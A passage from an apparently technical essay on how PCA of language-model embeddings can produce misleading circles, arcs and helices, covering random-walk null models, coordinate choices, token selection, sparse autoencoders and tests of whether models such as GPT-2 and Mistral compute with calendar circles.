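Fu and colleagues attribute this to the Chinese remainder theorem. A remainder after division by 10 is equivalent to a pair of remainders, after division by 2 and by 5, so a network can solve two smaller problems independently. The number 15 splits into 3 and 5 in the same way, but 16 has no such split because its only prime factor is 2. The theorem explains part of the pattern, but not why the base-16 model failed to separate odd numbers from even ones, since the parity of a sum depends only on the parity of the two numbers in any base.

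## Waves and arcs that any smooth ordering produces

When neighbours in a sequence are similar, PCA returns components that look like sine waves even if nothing in the sequence repeats. Plotting the first two gives an arc, which is easy to mistake for part of a circle. Slow waves, which complete only a turn or so over the whole sequence, are therefore harder to interpret than fast ones. A wave of period 10, for example, completes ten turns over a hundred numbers, far too many for smooth similarity between neighbours to explain.

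### The random walk

A random walk starts at the origin and adds a new random vector at every step, so each position includes all the earlier steps, but the steps follow no pattern. In *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) derived the result of applying PCA to such a walk. They approximate the Gram matrix by a circulant matrix, but a shorter derivation exists.

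If the space has many more dimensions than the walk has steps, the steps are almost perpendicular to one another. Let each have length 1. By Pythagoras, the squared distance between positions s and t is then |s − t|, so the entries of the centred Gram matrix are −½|s − t| plus terms that depend on s alone or on t alone. Let u be an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ whose entries sum to zero. As a function of s, |s − t| is a straight line with a single bend at s = t, so taking second differences removes everything except that bend:

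λ(u_(s+1) − 2u_s + u_(s−1)) = −u_s.

The curvature of u is proportional to −u, which is the defining property of sine and cosine waves. The first differences show that the wave must also be flat at both ends of the walk, so it has to complete a whole number of half-turns. For a walk of n steps, component k therefore follows

cos(πkt/n), with eigenvalue λ_k = 1 / (2(1 − cos(πk/n))) ≈ n²/(π²k²).

The eigenvalues add up to about n²/6, so component k holds a share 6/(π²k²) of the variance. The first component holds 61%, the second 15% and the third 7%. The first twelve components together hold 95%, regardless of how many thousands of dimensions the walk has.

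Write θ for πt/n. The first two coordinates are a cos θ and (a/2) cos 2θ for some constant a, and because cos 2θ = 2 cos² θ − 1, every point lies on the curve

y = x²/a − a/2.

This is a parabola, twice as wide as it is high. The walk never comes back to where it started, and its first and last positions are further apart than any other two. But these positions have the same second coordinate, so the walk seems to travel steadily along the first component while moving away along the second and then coming back.

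Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated a random walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, and its projection onto each pair of components closely matched the predicted Lissajous curve. The distribution of the steps hardly matters, as long as they average to zero and vary in many more directions than there are steps. With few dimensions the pattern is weaker. The forum post *the purposeful drunkard* shows a walk in 5 dimensions that still looks random on its first two components, while a walk in 500 dimensions gives a clean arc. The risk of such arcs is high with embedding tables, because a researcher typically plots between seven and a thousand tokens whose vectors have hundreds or thousands of coordinates.

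### Smoothness and shifts

Neuroscientists found the same problem in recordings of brain activity. Shinn (2023) named these waves "phantom oscillations" and traced them to two common properties of data: smoothness over time or space, as in a random walk, and a pattern that appears in many observations at slightly different times.

A blog post by Konstantin (2012) demonstrates the second cause with a simple example. It starts with a list of 50 random values, each repeated five times, and makes 1,000 copies, each shifted by a random amount. PCA on the copies returns sine and cosine waves, although the original list is jagged and has no period. This happens because the similarity between two places in the list, averaged over all shifts, depends only on how far apart they are, and data with this property has Fourier waves as its principal components. In an embedding table, the columns can act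 like the shifted copies. If one column is high for the numbers around 20, another for those around 30 and so on, PCA will combine these humps into waves.

In their commentary on Shinn's work, *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, Dyer and Kording (2023) point out that researchers have known since the early 1990s that PCA on natural images produces Fourier-like components, because nearby pixels tend to have similar brightness. Their main worry is about inferring the structure of data from its principal components, since very different data can share the same ones. They illustrate this with a Gaussian cloud, a mixture of several clouds and a line drawing of a dinosaur. They also warn that more specialised methods aren't automatically safer. For example, jPCA, a technique for finding rotations in brain activity, has found them where there were none.

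Biologists know the arc as the horseshoe effect. *Systematic analysis on the horse-shoe-like effect in PCA plots of scRNA-seq data* examined it in single-cell measurements of gene activity. In simulated data with a band structure, the first two components were again trigonometric.

### Years: real similarity, no cycle

Such an arc can still be meaningful. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* derives nearly the same curves for historical years from the statistics of text, as part of the theory that explains the circle of months. Unlike months, years have two ends, since 2020 is not next to 1700.

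The paper places the years evenly between x = −1 and x = 1 and assumes that their co-occurrence falls as exp(−distance/σ). The components are then

sin(k₁x), cos(k₂x), sin(k₃x), cos(k₄x), …

with the mean subtracted from each cosine. Every wave has its own frequency and its own variance, a_n² = 2σ/(1 + σ²k_n²), so none of them form pairs. The frequencies are not whole numbers of turns either. The first one, for example, solves k₁ = π − arctan(σk₁).

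When σ is very large, these are exactly the waves of the random walk. When σ is smaller, the waves complete more turns. At σ = 0.5, where similarity falls by a factor of 2.7 over a quarter of the sequence, the first component completes 0.73 of a turn and the second 1.11, and they account for 35% and 20% of the variance. The first component turns back near the ends, which bends the parabola into a horseshoe. One would therefore expect an open sequence with similar neighbours to produce a horseshoe like the one Wennberg and Henter found for numbers in ALBERT's embeddings.

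Projections of word embeddings for the years 1700 to 2020, computed from Wikipedia, onto different pairs of components gave the Lissajous curves that the theory predicts, apart from kinks at the world wars. The activations of Gemma 2 2B showed a similar open loop. They also contained a real repetition. Years with the same last digits, such as 1735, 1835 and 1935, had unusually similar activations because this model reads numbers digit by digit.

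The same arc can therefore come from text or from noise. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also studied a random walk that shrinks towards the origin by a fixed fraction before every step. In many dimensions, the walk settles at a constant distance from the origin, and the similarity between two positions then falls exponentially with the time between them. This is the same formula assumed for the similarity between years, so PCA gives the same picture for the walk and the years.

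A random walk is in order because each position was built from the last one, but a word-embedding model isn't given the order of the years. Finding 1850 between 1849 and 1851 is therefore informative, and shuffling the labels would destroy the match. The arc doesn't support the further claim that years far apart are alike because they occupy similar places in a cycle, so "phantom" is a fair description of the oscillation, though not of the order.

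The paper proves that a linear probe can recover the year from these vectors despite the waves, with an error that shrinks as more components are included. A successful linear probe is therefore weak evidence that the tokens lie on a straight line.

### A curve that ripples in six dimensions

Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, tracks how many characters a line of text already contains to decide when to break it. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's layer 2 activations for each count from 1 to 150 and ran PCA on the 150 averages. Six components held 95% of the variance. The first three showed a twisting curve like a helix, and the next three showed a more complicated twist. A linear probe on the activations after layer 1 predicts the count with an R² of 0.985, which on its own might suggest a number line.

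The task isn't cyclic, since adding characters to a 150-character line doesn't bring the count back to one. Similarities between counts still fall and rise again with distance, which is the ringing described earlier. Gurnee and colleagues reproduced it in a simulation of 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions. Each point attracted its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled all the others, and the points settled into a rippled curve. The simulation used a closed loop to avoid dealing with ends. Since ripples appear both in this loop and in the open range of character counts, they can't be used to tell whether the underlying quantity is open or closed.

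The model uses these particular ripples. Removing the subspace of the leading components damaged its predictions mainly where the next token was a line break, and moving the activation to the average for a different count changed whether the model broke the line. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a curve works better than a line here because keeping 150 counts distinguishable on a line would require some vectors to be much longer than others, and normalisation would shrink the differences between them. A curve can keep the vectors at similar lengths. An attention head can also rotate the curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width, which it can't do with a single dimension.

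### The helix in GPT-2's position table

Gurnee and colleagues mention GPT-2 as one of the earliest cases of such a curve. GPT-2 marks each token's position by adding a vector from a learned table with 1,024 rows. In GPT-2 small, the first three principal components explain about 90% of the table's variance, and the positions form a helix when plotted on them. The same shape appears in the medium and large versions and in five replications trained at Stanford, but barely in GPT-2 XL, the largest version.

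Comparison with a smooth null weakens the evidence that GPT-2 uses the turns of the helix as a clock to tell positions apart. The first three principal components of a random walk already hold 83% of its variance, so a figure of 90% is not remarkable. They also form a twisted arc in three dimensions, which could be mistaken for a short piece of helix.

A proper helix, by contrast, needs two waves of similar size that complete the same number of turns, plus a steady trend. A random walk's components complete half a turn, one turn and one and a half turns, and each is smaller than the one before. The more full loops the helix has, the less plausible smoothness becomes as an explanation, because all the slower waves would have to be missing. The Stanford models have more loops than OpenAI's, so smoothness is a less plausible explanation for theirs.

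The argument about rotation could apply here too, because attention heads often need to look back a fixed number of tokens, and on a helix the same motion does this from every position. This is a reason a helix would be useful, but it doesn't show that GPT-2 uses it. The first position in the table is an extreme outlier and has to be left out of the plots, and the last is a milder one. Leaving out the first hundred positions makes the helix in OpenAI's models noticeably cleaner.

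### The helix of protons and neutrons

In *From Neurons to Neutrons*, Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) argue explicitly that their helix is not just an artifact of smooth ordering. They trained networks to predict properties of 3,363 atomic nuclei, such as the binding energy that holds a nucleus together. The inputs are the numbers of protons and neutrons, each a separate token with its own learned embedding, as in the networks for modular addition. On the first three principal components, the embeddings form a helix in numerical order.

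Kitouni and colleagues offer several reasons to take it seriously:

- Keeping only a fairly small number of principal components preserves most of the network's accuracy.
- The components contain more than smooth waves, including a clear split between even and odd numbers.
- The helix appears only in networks trained to predict binding energy.
- Changing the shape of a fitted helix changes the predictions in an orderly way. Stretching it along its axis shifts the predicted energies by a constant, and widening it sharpens their fall on either side of the most stable nuclei.

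The first of these points is only weak evidence for the helix. The leading components of any smooth sequence hold most of its information, and binding energy grows fairly steadily with the size of the nucleus, so a helix that only reflected smooth order would preserve accuracy too. The even–odd split is much harder to explain by smooth order. It separates each number from its immediate neighbours, whereas a random walk of 118 steps would put only about 0.01% of its variance into its fastest wave. The split also has a plausible physical cause, since protons and neutrons tend to form pairs. But it is a separate feature from the helix, and it could be real even if the helix only reflects smooth order.

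The last two points concern the helix itself. The helix depends on the training target, so PCA alone doesn't produce it, although a different target could also change how smooth the embeddings are. The experiment with the fitted helix shows that the network responds to positions along and around the curve, but the researchers fitted the helix to the part of the plot that looked most like one. Overall, there is good evidence that the network uses these components, but less complete evidence that the turns reflect anything beyond a smooth ordering that suits binding energy.

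### Telling a cycle from an open sequence

The natural comparison for a circle is a random walk that returns to its starting point. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein note in passing that the circulant matrix in their derivation describes exactly such a closed walk. Its waves come in pairs:

| Component | Open walk: share of variance | Open walk: turns | Closed walk: share of variance | Closed walk: turns |
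|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.8% | ½ | 30.4% | 1 |
| 2 | 15.2% | 1 | 30.4% | 1 |
| 3 | 6.8% | 1½ | 7.6% | 2 |
| 4 | 3.8% | 2 | 7.6% | 2 |

Equal eigenvalues at one frequency are therefore the most obvious sign of a cycle. The total Fourier power at a frequency can't distinguish a closed walk from an open one, because for long walks frequency f holds 6/(π²f²) of the power in both cases. The separate lengths of the vectors c_f and s_f can. They are equal in the closed walk, but in the open walk the squared length of s_f is three times that of c_f.

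Even paired eigenvalues can mislead when similarity has a short range, because an open sequence can produce them too. In the earlier example of twelve months in which only neighbours are similar, lowering the similarity between December and January from 0.5 to 0 opens the sequence. Its first two eigenvalues are then 1.89 and 1.77, a ratio of 0.94, and they account for 36% of the variance, compared with 37% for the closed year. The two components have purities of 0.98 and 0.90 at frequency 1, and the median step from one month to the next is 31 degrees. On these measures the open sequence does about as well as the real months in Storan and colleagues' embeddings.

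The open sequence can be recognised by the gap between December and January, which are 78 degrees apart on the plot instead of 30. The gap is clearer in the full space, where they are 1.41 apart and all other neighbours are 1 apart. The best place to check whether a sequence closes is therefore the table of dot products, before PCA has discarded anything. If the months form a cycle, December and January should be about as similar as other neighbours, and pairs ten months apart in the list should be about as similar as pairs two months apart. Wikipedia co-occurrences meet both conditions, because the months' block is close to circulant, including its corners, and this is better evidence for a cycle than the roundness of the plot.

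For longer sequences, researchers can also test whether a wave is a real period by changing the range of tokens. The waves of an open sequence stretch to fit the range, so random walks of 500 and 1,000 steps give the same arc, and the curve of historical years keeps its general shape when the first and last years change. A real period keeps its length, as with last digits, which repeat every ten numbers whether the list stops at 99 or at 999. The same check would help to decide what the turns in GPT-2's position table are. Smoothness also doesn't produce isolated peaks, because the power of a random walk falls steadily as the frequency rises. Smoothness alone therefore doesn't explain the sharp peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10 in number embeddings, but it could explain a single turn over the numbers 0 to 99, like the period of 100 in the number helix.

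The most general safeguard is to simulate the alternative. A commenter on *the purposeful drunkard* suggests shuffling the data to destroy its correlations and comparing the eigenvalues before and after. This would rule out pure noise, but any smooth sequence would pass, so it can't separate a cycle from an arc. A suitable null model has to be smooth and open. For a set of n tokens with similarity q between neighbours, one can start with a random vector x_1 and generate

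x_(t+1) = q x_t + √(1 − q²) · (new random vector of the same typical length),

stopping after n vectors. The mean of the real tokens' vocabulary should be subtracted before estimating q, since otherwise a component that all tokens share would make the null too smooth. Running the whole procedure on a thousand such sequences, including any choice among several planes, shows how often an open sequence produces a gap as small and a pair as equal as the real one.

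With seven weekdays, the comparison may well be inconclusive. Only Sunday and Monday are six places apart in the list, and only two pairs are five places apart, so the evidence for closure rests on three similarities. Any one can be unusual for reasons unrelated to closure.

When a test of this kind is inconclusive, evidence from outside the plot can settle the matter. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, followed small transformers through training and saw their paths turn around on the second component, as a random walk's would. They treat the turn as meaningful only because it coincides with the lowest point of the network's error on unfamiliar tasks, which is measured separately. Another comment on *the purposeful drunkard* makes the point that a curve can look like a Lissajous curve and still have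 turning points that mark real stages of development.

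## What the leading components omit or distort

A plot of the first two principal components can fail to show a real circle. It can also show a convincing ring that depends on which planes, tokens or coordinates the researcher happened to try. These errors have sources other than smooth ordering and need their own remedies.

### What varies most across a vocabulary

The strongest directions in a whole embedding table usually have little to do with months or weekdays. In GPT-2 small, the largest singular direction of the uncentred table is almost parallel to the mean token vector, and a token's position along it partly reflects how common it is. The next two directions separate tokens that begin with a space from those that don't.

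In *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, Miyashita (2026) decomposed the unembedding matrices of three models and listed the 20 highest-scoring tokens for each of the first 30 directions. In GPT-OSS-120B, the top tokens for the first direction were punctuation and common words such as "the" and "and". In Gemma 2 2B, they were English words in pre-nineteenth-century spellings, with the long s that looks like an f. Several of the most coherent directions in Qwen2.5-1.5B consisted of Korean characters. The leading directions reflected grammar, training text or script, depending on the model.

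The first singular value of W_U was 1.9 times the second in GPT-OSS-120B, 3.8 times in Gemma and 5.9 times in Qwen. Miyashita suggests that a few dominant directions make Gemma's output easier to control. But the analysis did not subtract the mean row of W_U, which does not affect predictions, except very slightly in Gemma 2. If the first direction is mostly this mean, as it is in GPT-2 small, its size is weak evidence that Gemma's output is easier to control. The lists also show only one end of each direction, although the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary.

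Subtracting the mean removes the common direction, but a few components still describe a vocabulary poorly. Wennberg and Henter (2024), in *Learned Transformer Position Embeddings Have a Low-Dimensional Structure*, compared the word and position tables of twelve ALBERT and BERT models:

| Table | Components in total | Variance in the first ten | Components needed for half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
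| ALBERT, words | 128 | 18–23% | 27–39 |
| BERT, words | 768 or 1,024 | 10–12% | 164–238 |
| ALBERT, positions | 128 | 68–100% | 4–7 |
| BERT, positions | 512 | 53–65% | 7–10 |

PCA suits position-embedding tables because their rows differ mainly in one way, their place in the text. In one ALBERT model, the first two components trace almost a full turn over the 512 positions. Words differ in many ways, so the leading components of the whole word-embedding table won't show a circle of the twelve months.

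Running PCA on the months alone solves this problem, but the months still differ in other ways. Points spaced evenly around a circle of radius r have a standard deviation of 0.71r along each axis. If a difference such as word frequency spreads the months more widely than this along another direction, that direction becomes the first component, and the circle's two axes become the second and third. One can then plot the later components, or estimate the frequency direction from other words, remove it from the month vectors and repeat the analysis, as long as the published plot mentions the removal.

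### Small variance, large effect

Components with little variance can still matter for predictions. Xu explains why by comparing two measures of a change in the final hidden vector. If the change moves the logit of token t by δ_t, the measures are

D = (1/V) Σ_{s<t} (δ_s − δ_t)² and F = ½ Σ_{s<t} p_s p_t (δ_s − δ_t)².

D is the squared distance that the logits move, ignoring any shift common to all of them. F approximates how much the predicted probabilities change when the change is small. D weights every pair of tokens equally, whereas F gives most weight to pairs in which both tokens are likely.

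Suppose only "Monday" and "Tuesday" are plausible, each with probability 50%. Raising one logit by ε and lowering the other by ε gives D = 2ε² and F = ε²/2. Doing the same to two implausible tokens gives the same D, but F is almost zero. Singular values measure D, so a direction can rank last even if it determines which of the two days is more likely.

Xu tested how removing 5%, 10% or 20% of the unembedding's directions affected the loss. In all ten models, removing the directions with the smallest singular values raised the loss more than removing random directions. Removing the directions with the smallest average F raised the loss less than removing random ones in every model at 10% and 20%, and in most models at 5%.

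Much of this effect comes from common words. Two frequent tokens chosen at random differ far more along the smallest directions than two tokens drawn uniformly from the vocabulary. *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings* (2026) is consistent with this. It estimates an average hidden vector from word frequencies and finds that the directions at the edges of the singular spectrum have the largest effect on the logits of frequent tokens and a much smaller effect on those of rare tokens.

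Months and weekdays are common words, so a vocabulary-wide PCA that keeps only the strongest directions may discard real differences between them. Ranking directions by their effect on predictions fixes this. For weekdays, this means collecting prompts in which the next word is a weekday and computing the average F for each component. Doing so gives up the main convenience of reading weights, which is not having to run the model.

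### Two circles of the same size

As noted earlier, PCA can mix circles of the same size. Suppose the twelve months lie on two circles of radius r, one at frequency 1 and one at frequency 2. With θ = 2πj/12, month j has the vector

x_j = r(cos θ a₁ + sin θ b₁ + cos 2θ a₂ + sin 2θ b₂),

where a₁, b₁, a₂ and b₂ are perpendicular unit vectors. Each wave has a squared length of 6r² over the twelve months, so all four eigenvalues are equal. Any four perpendicular directions in this space are then valid principal components, including

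q₁ = (a₁ + a₂)/√2, q₂ = (b₁ + b₂)/√2, q₃ = (a₁ − a₂)/√2 and q₄ = (b₁ − b₂)/√2.

On the first two of these, month j has the coordinates

(r/√2) · (cos θ + cos 2θ, sin θ + sin 2θ).

Its distance from the centre is √2 r |cos(θ/2)|, which falls from 1.41r for January to zero for July. May and September share a point. Neither circle is visible here or in any other pair of components:

| Components | Appearance |
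|---|---|
| 1 and 2, or 3 and 4 | A large loop with a small loop inside it |
| 1 and 3 | An arc on which February coincides with December, March with November and so on |
| 2 and 4 | A figure of eight |
| 1 and 4, or 2 and 3 | Three petals that meet at the centre |

The Fourier projection recovers both circles. Multiplying the vectors by cos θ and adding them up gives

c₁ = Σ_j x_j cos(2πj/12) = 6r a₁,

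because the other three waves sum to zero when multiplied by this one. In the same way, s₁ = 6r b₁, so projecting onto c₁ and s₁ shows the first circle, while c₂ and s₂ give the second. This works whichever components the PCA software returned.

When the order of the tokens is unknown, their distances from the centre are a clue. Every month is √2 r from the centre across all four components, even if the distances look uneven in each plane.

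Exact equality is unusual, but similar sizes are enough. In Musat's simulation of modular addition, for example, the circles ended up about equally large. If two waves have eigenvalues λ₁ and λ₂, and irregularities in the Gram matrix couple them by an amount ε, the components turn by an angle φ, where

tan 2φ = 2ε/(λ₁ − λ₂).

When ε is half the gap between the eigenvalues, φ is 22.5 degrees and each component takes 15% of its variance from the wrong frequency.

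This mixing can affect automatic classification. Zhong and colleagues count a network's embeddings as circular if the first four components have an average purity of at least 99.5%. The two perfect circles above would score 50% after mixing. They would fail even if all four components turned by just over 4 degrees, which takes a coupling of only 7% of the gap.

The paper describes the failing embeddings as forming no circle on any plane, but its measure covers only the principal components. Searching all planes would be no better a criterion, because the number embeddings almost certainly contain circles of every frequency even before training.

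### How easily labels fall in order by chance

If the labels for the seven days of the week fall at random around a centre, they have 6! = 720 possible circular orders, or 360 if clockwise and anticlockwise versions count as the same. Only one of these 360 is the order of the week, so a random plot has a 1 in 360 chance of showing the days in order.

Six principal components give fifteen planes, and the chance that at least one shows the days in order by accident is about 4%, assuming the planes are independent. Examining both W_E and W_U raises the chance to about 8%. For one matrix, also accepting the orders for frequencies 2 and 3 raises it to about 12%. A researcher who decides beforehand to plot only components 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and 5 and 6 keeps the chance below 1%, but may miss a circle that lies in a different pair.

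Twelve labels have 11!/2 = 19,958,400 distinct circular orders. Even across fifteen planes, the probability of finding the months in calendar order by chance is about 1 in 1.3 million. Chance could therefore explain finding the days of the week in order, but not the months of the year.

These figures assume that the vectors are unrelated to the labels, which is a very weak alternative. A model that only distinguishes the weekend from the working week may place Saturday and Sunday side by side. Only 120 orders do this, so the correct order is three times as likely to appear by chance, and the chance of finding it in at least one of fifteen planes is about 12%. If a model groups the months by season but otherwise arranges them at random, 3,888 orders remain, and the calendar order is more than 5,000 times as likely as under complete randomness.

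If similarity falls steadily with distance along an open list, the items should appear in the correct order around the centre of the first two components. For example, seven successive positions of a random walk in many dimensions always appear in sequence around the centre, with a gap of about 129 degrees between the last and the first.

Shuffling all the labels can rule out only the weakest alternative, that the labels are unrelated to the positions. A better test shuffles labels only within groups. Shuffling the working days among themselves and swapping the weekend days gives 240 arrangements, and shuffling months within each season gives 1,296. If the true labels fit the circle better than nearly all of these, the model encodes more than the broad grouping. Testing whether the sequence closes still requires a null model in which the sequence is smooth but open.

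### Changing coordinates without changing predictions

PCA also depends on the coordinate system. The softmax uses the rows of W_U only through their dot products with the normalised hidden vector z. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, point out that one can multiply every row by an invertible matrix A and compensate in z:

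(A w_t) · (A⁻ᵀ z) = w_t · z.

Every probability stays the same, but the dot products between rows change, and so do the principal components. If the chosen rows are linearly independent, one choice of A makes them perpendicular and equally long, which erases any circle. Another choice of A puts the months almost exactly on a circle in alphabetical order.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) classifies common measurements by which changes of coordinates leave them unchanged. Applying any invertible matrix to a set of centred vectors preserves the dimension of their span. The leading principal components keep their meaning only under rotations, reflections, shifts and uniform scaling, because PCA ranks directions by how much the vectors vary along them.

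A transformer allows fewer changes of basis than the softmax alone, because its normalisation layers depend on the length of the hidden vector. Rotating that vector leaves its root mean square unchanged, but stretching it along one direction usually doesn't. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) proves that rotating W_E, W_U and all the matrices in between can leave the output of a network with RMSNorm unchanged, once the learned weights γ are folded into the neighbouring matrices. The paper extends this to LayerNorm by moving its mean subtraction into the preceding matrices.

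Sweeney (2026) shows in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* that when γ is left in place, RMSNorm allows only reordering the coordinates and flipping their signs, which rules out most rotations. The proof requires that no two coordinates have the same γ entries in every layer, which was true of all five public models Sweeney checked. LayerNorm allows reordering the coordinates and flipping all their signs together.

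None of these changes affects a PCA plot, because they all preserve the dot products between rows. The plotting procedure folds γ into W_U, which removes the remaining freedom to rescale individual coordinates of W_U. For a given architecture, arbitrary coordinates are therefore a much smaller problem than the softmax argument suggests.

This problem is more serious inside attention, where the network compares a "query" vector from one position with a "key" vector from another by taking their dot product. Yao and colleagues note that multiplying the queries by any invertible matrix and the keys by its inverse transpose leaves these dot products unchanged. In an ordinary attention head, a circle in a plot of keys may therefore be round only because of an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

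Even for W_U, a well-defined plot may not be meaningful. The model never computes the dot product of two rows of W_U, so it's fair to question whether that dot product measures similarity. Weight decay gives some reason to use ordinary Euclidean length, since it penalises long vectors during training. Yao and colleagues accept that the geometry of one set of weights is a fact about those weights, but they ask for evidence from several training runs before anyone draws a broader conclusion.

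### The causal inner product

Park and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary dot product with a causal inner product, in which the directions for causally separable concepts are perpendicular. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely without changing the other. For example, the changes from English to French and from male to female are causally separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations.

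Finding it directly would require the directions of a very large number of concepts. Park and colleagues instead assume that, for a word drawn evenly from the vocabulary, the value of one concept carries no information about the other. This leads to a family of inner products with d free numbers. They have no principle for choosing among them and take the simplest:

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Σ⁻¹ v,

where Σ is the covariance matrix of all the unembedding vectors. If one multiplies every row by A, Σ becomes AΣAᵀ and the two factors of A cancel:

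(Au)ᵀ (AΣAᵀ)⁻¹ (Av) = uᵀ Σ⁻¹ v.

The result is the same in every coordinate system, which solves the original problem.

Multiplying the weekdays' rows by Σ^(−1/2) and then running PCA as usual plots them this way. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) uses the same transformation, called whitening, to compare concepts across languages. It doesn't force the weekdays onto a circle, because it equalises variances over the whole vocabulary. The whitening option in PCA software equalises them over only the seven plotted days.

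However, whitening can make vectors look unrelated even when they are related. If a vocabulary has just one more token than the embedding space has dimensions, whitening puts all the tokens at equal distances from one another, so no circle remains. Real vocabularies are larger, so the effect is only partial. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that the perpendicular directions reported in this line of work occur practically everywhere, even where the theory gives no reason to expect them. Perpendicular concepts are therefore weak evidence that whitening gives the right inner product.

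The covariance matrix also counts every token equally, so archaic spellings and fragments of rarely used scripts have as much influence as common words. The logit distance D also weights tokens equally, and Xu's results show that it can be a poor predictor of changes in probabilities. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) instead studies the geometry of the softmax distribution. Likely tokens matter most in that geometry, so it changes with the prediction, and no single plot of W_U can show it for every context.

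The causal inner product does not apply directly to W_E. Park and colleagues use the word "embedding" for the final hidden vector, and their argument is about that vector's product with W_U. For a circle in W_U, a sensible check is to plot it with both the Euclidean and causal inner products. If the circle appears in only one plot, the conclusion depends on the choice of inner product, which the model's predictions don't determine.

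### Choosing the tokens supplies the concept

Researchers choose the category when they run PCA on only the vectors for the twelve month names, and they supply the order when they connect the points from January to December. The resulting ring shows how the vectors differ within this set, but it is not evidence that the model represents months as a category or that the plane is used only for months.

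Leaving out tokens that don't fit makes the problem worse. Of the 360 possible orders of the days of the week, 29 count as correct if any one day can be dropped. This raises the chance of an apparent success from 0.3% to 8% in one plane, and from 4% to about 72% across fifteen independent planes. Researchers should therefore leave out a token only for a reason known in advance, such as the second meaning of "May".

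Selection can also happen in reverse, when a researcher starts with a component and then looks for a concept that fits it. Miyashita measures the coherence of each direction by the average cosine between its 20 highest-scoring tokens, which reaches 0.88 in Gemma. Choosing tokens that lie far along the same direction guarantees some similarity between them, and not subtracting the mean raises the cosines further. A fair comparison would calculate the same average for the 20 highest-scoring tokens along random directions.

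One test of a circle is to add words that the theory doesn't place on it, such as "week", "yesterday" and "annual" for a circle of months. If the circle still appears in the leading components, it depends less on the original list of words. Another test is to check whether the nearest neighbours of "January" in the whole table include the other months.

One can also project every token in the vocabulary onto the same plane. If the centred rows have length 1 and 2,304 dimensions, an unrelated token typically lands about 0.03 from the centre, and the furthest of 256,000 lands about 0.10 away. Tokens well beyond 0.10 share the plane with the months. If the co-occurrence explanation is right, there should be some such tokens, with "ski" on the side of the winter months and "beach" on the side of the summer months.

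## Whether language models compute with their circles

A ring of weekdays can be round, closed and separate from everything else in a model, yet play no part in its predictions. Researchers test whether a model uses the ring by changing the part of an activation that lies in the ring's plane and checking how the answer changes. These experiments show that some models get the day or month from its position on a circle, and that at least one then computes the answer using different circles, which represent numbers.

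### Finding circles with sparse autoencoders

Most searches for circles start from a list of tokens. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* instead searched whole layers of activations, using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites each activation x as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary:

x ≈ D ReLU(E x).

The columns of D are the dictionary vectors, usually called features, and E determines how much of each one goes into the sum. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on active features, so only a few features contribute to any one activation.

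The autoencoder cannot represent every point on a circle with a single direction. If only two or three features covered the plane, most points would need several of them at once, which the penalty discourages. The autoencoder therefore tends to learn many features that point to different places round the circle, each active over a short arc. Neighbouring features have a high cosine similarity, so grouping features by similarity should collect those that belong to one circle. This procedure recovered both circles in a test on artificial data with two circles in perpendicular planes.

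The researchers sorted about 25,000 features from layer 7 of GPT-2 small into 1,000 clusters, and 65,536 features from layer 8 of Mistral 7B into about 2,700. For each cluster, they rebuilt the activations from that cluster's features alone and ran PCA on them. This revealed circles of weekdays and months in both models, and a ring of twentieth-century years in GPT-2. Years don't repeat, so that ring may be only a smooth open sequence bent into an arc.

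The circles usually lay in the second and third components. The first component reflected how strongly the cluster was active, and the circle's radius grew with it, so the points formed a cone.

The researchers also scored each cluster automatically. One score measures how strongly two coordinates depend on each other under any rotation of the axes, and the other measures how many points fall in a narrow band around a line. A circle should score high on the first and low on the second. Among GPT-2's 1,000 clusters, the weekdays ranked 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th. The circles are unusual by a measure that ignores their labels, although several clusters with no obvious meaning ranked above them.

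### GPT-2 has the circles but can't answer the questions

To see whether models use these circles, the same researchers wrote prompts that amount to addition modulo 7 or 12, such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Pairing each of the seven days with intervals of one to seven days gives 49 prompts, and the equivalent pairing for months gives 144.

| Model | Weekdays correct, of 49 | Months correct, of 144 |
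|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Always giving the same answer | 7 | 12 |

GPT-2 does no better at the arithmetic than a fixed guess, even though its weekdays and months lie on circles in calendar order. Having the circles is therefore not enough to do the arithmetic. This fits with *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, which explains calendar circles as a result of co-occurrence statistics. GPT-2 may still use its circles for something else, such as predicting seasonal words.

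Both larger models fail at the same problem when it is written in mathematical notation, such as 5 + 3 (mod 7), so their method for months is not a general method for modular arithmetic. Of Mistral's 19 wrong answers about months, 17 are one month too early. Small errors in an angle would cause near misses like these, but so would small errors in position on a number line.

### Moving a prompt to another day

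The main experiment in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* replaces a day's position on the circle and leaves the text of the prompt alone. For the weekdays, it has three steps:

1. Record the activation at the weekday's token in one layer for every prompt, and keep the first five principal components.
2. Fit a linear map from these five coordinates to the ideal points (cos(2πj/7), sin(2πj/7)), where j is the number of the day. This map, a circular probe, picks out a plane.
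3. In each prompt, move the activation to another day's ideal point in that plane, and set everything outside the plane to its average over all prompts.

The averaging in step 3 removes information about the day from the rest of that activation. If the model then answers as though the prompt had named the new day, the two coordinates in the plane must be enough to determine which day it starts from.

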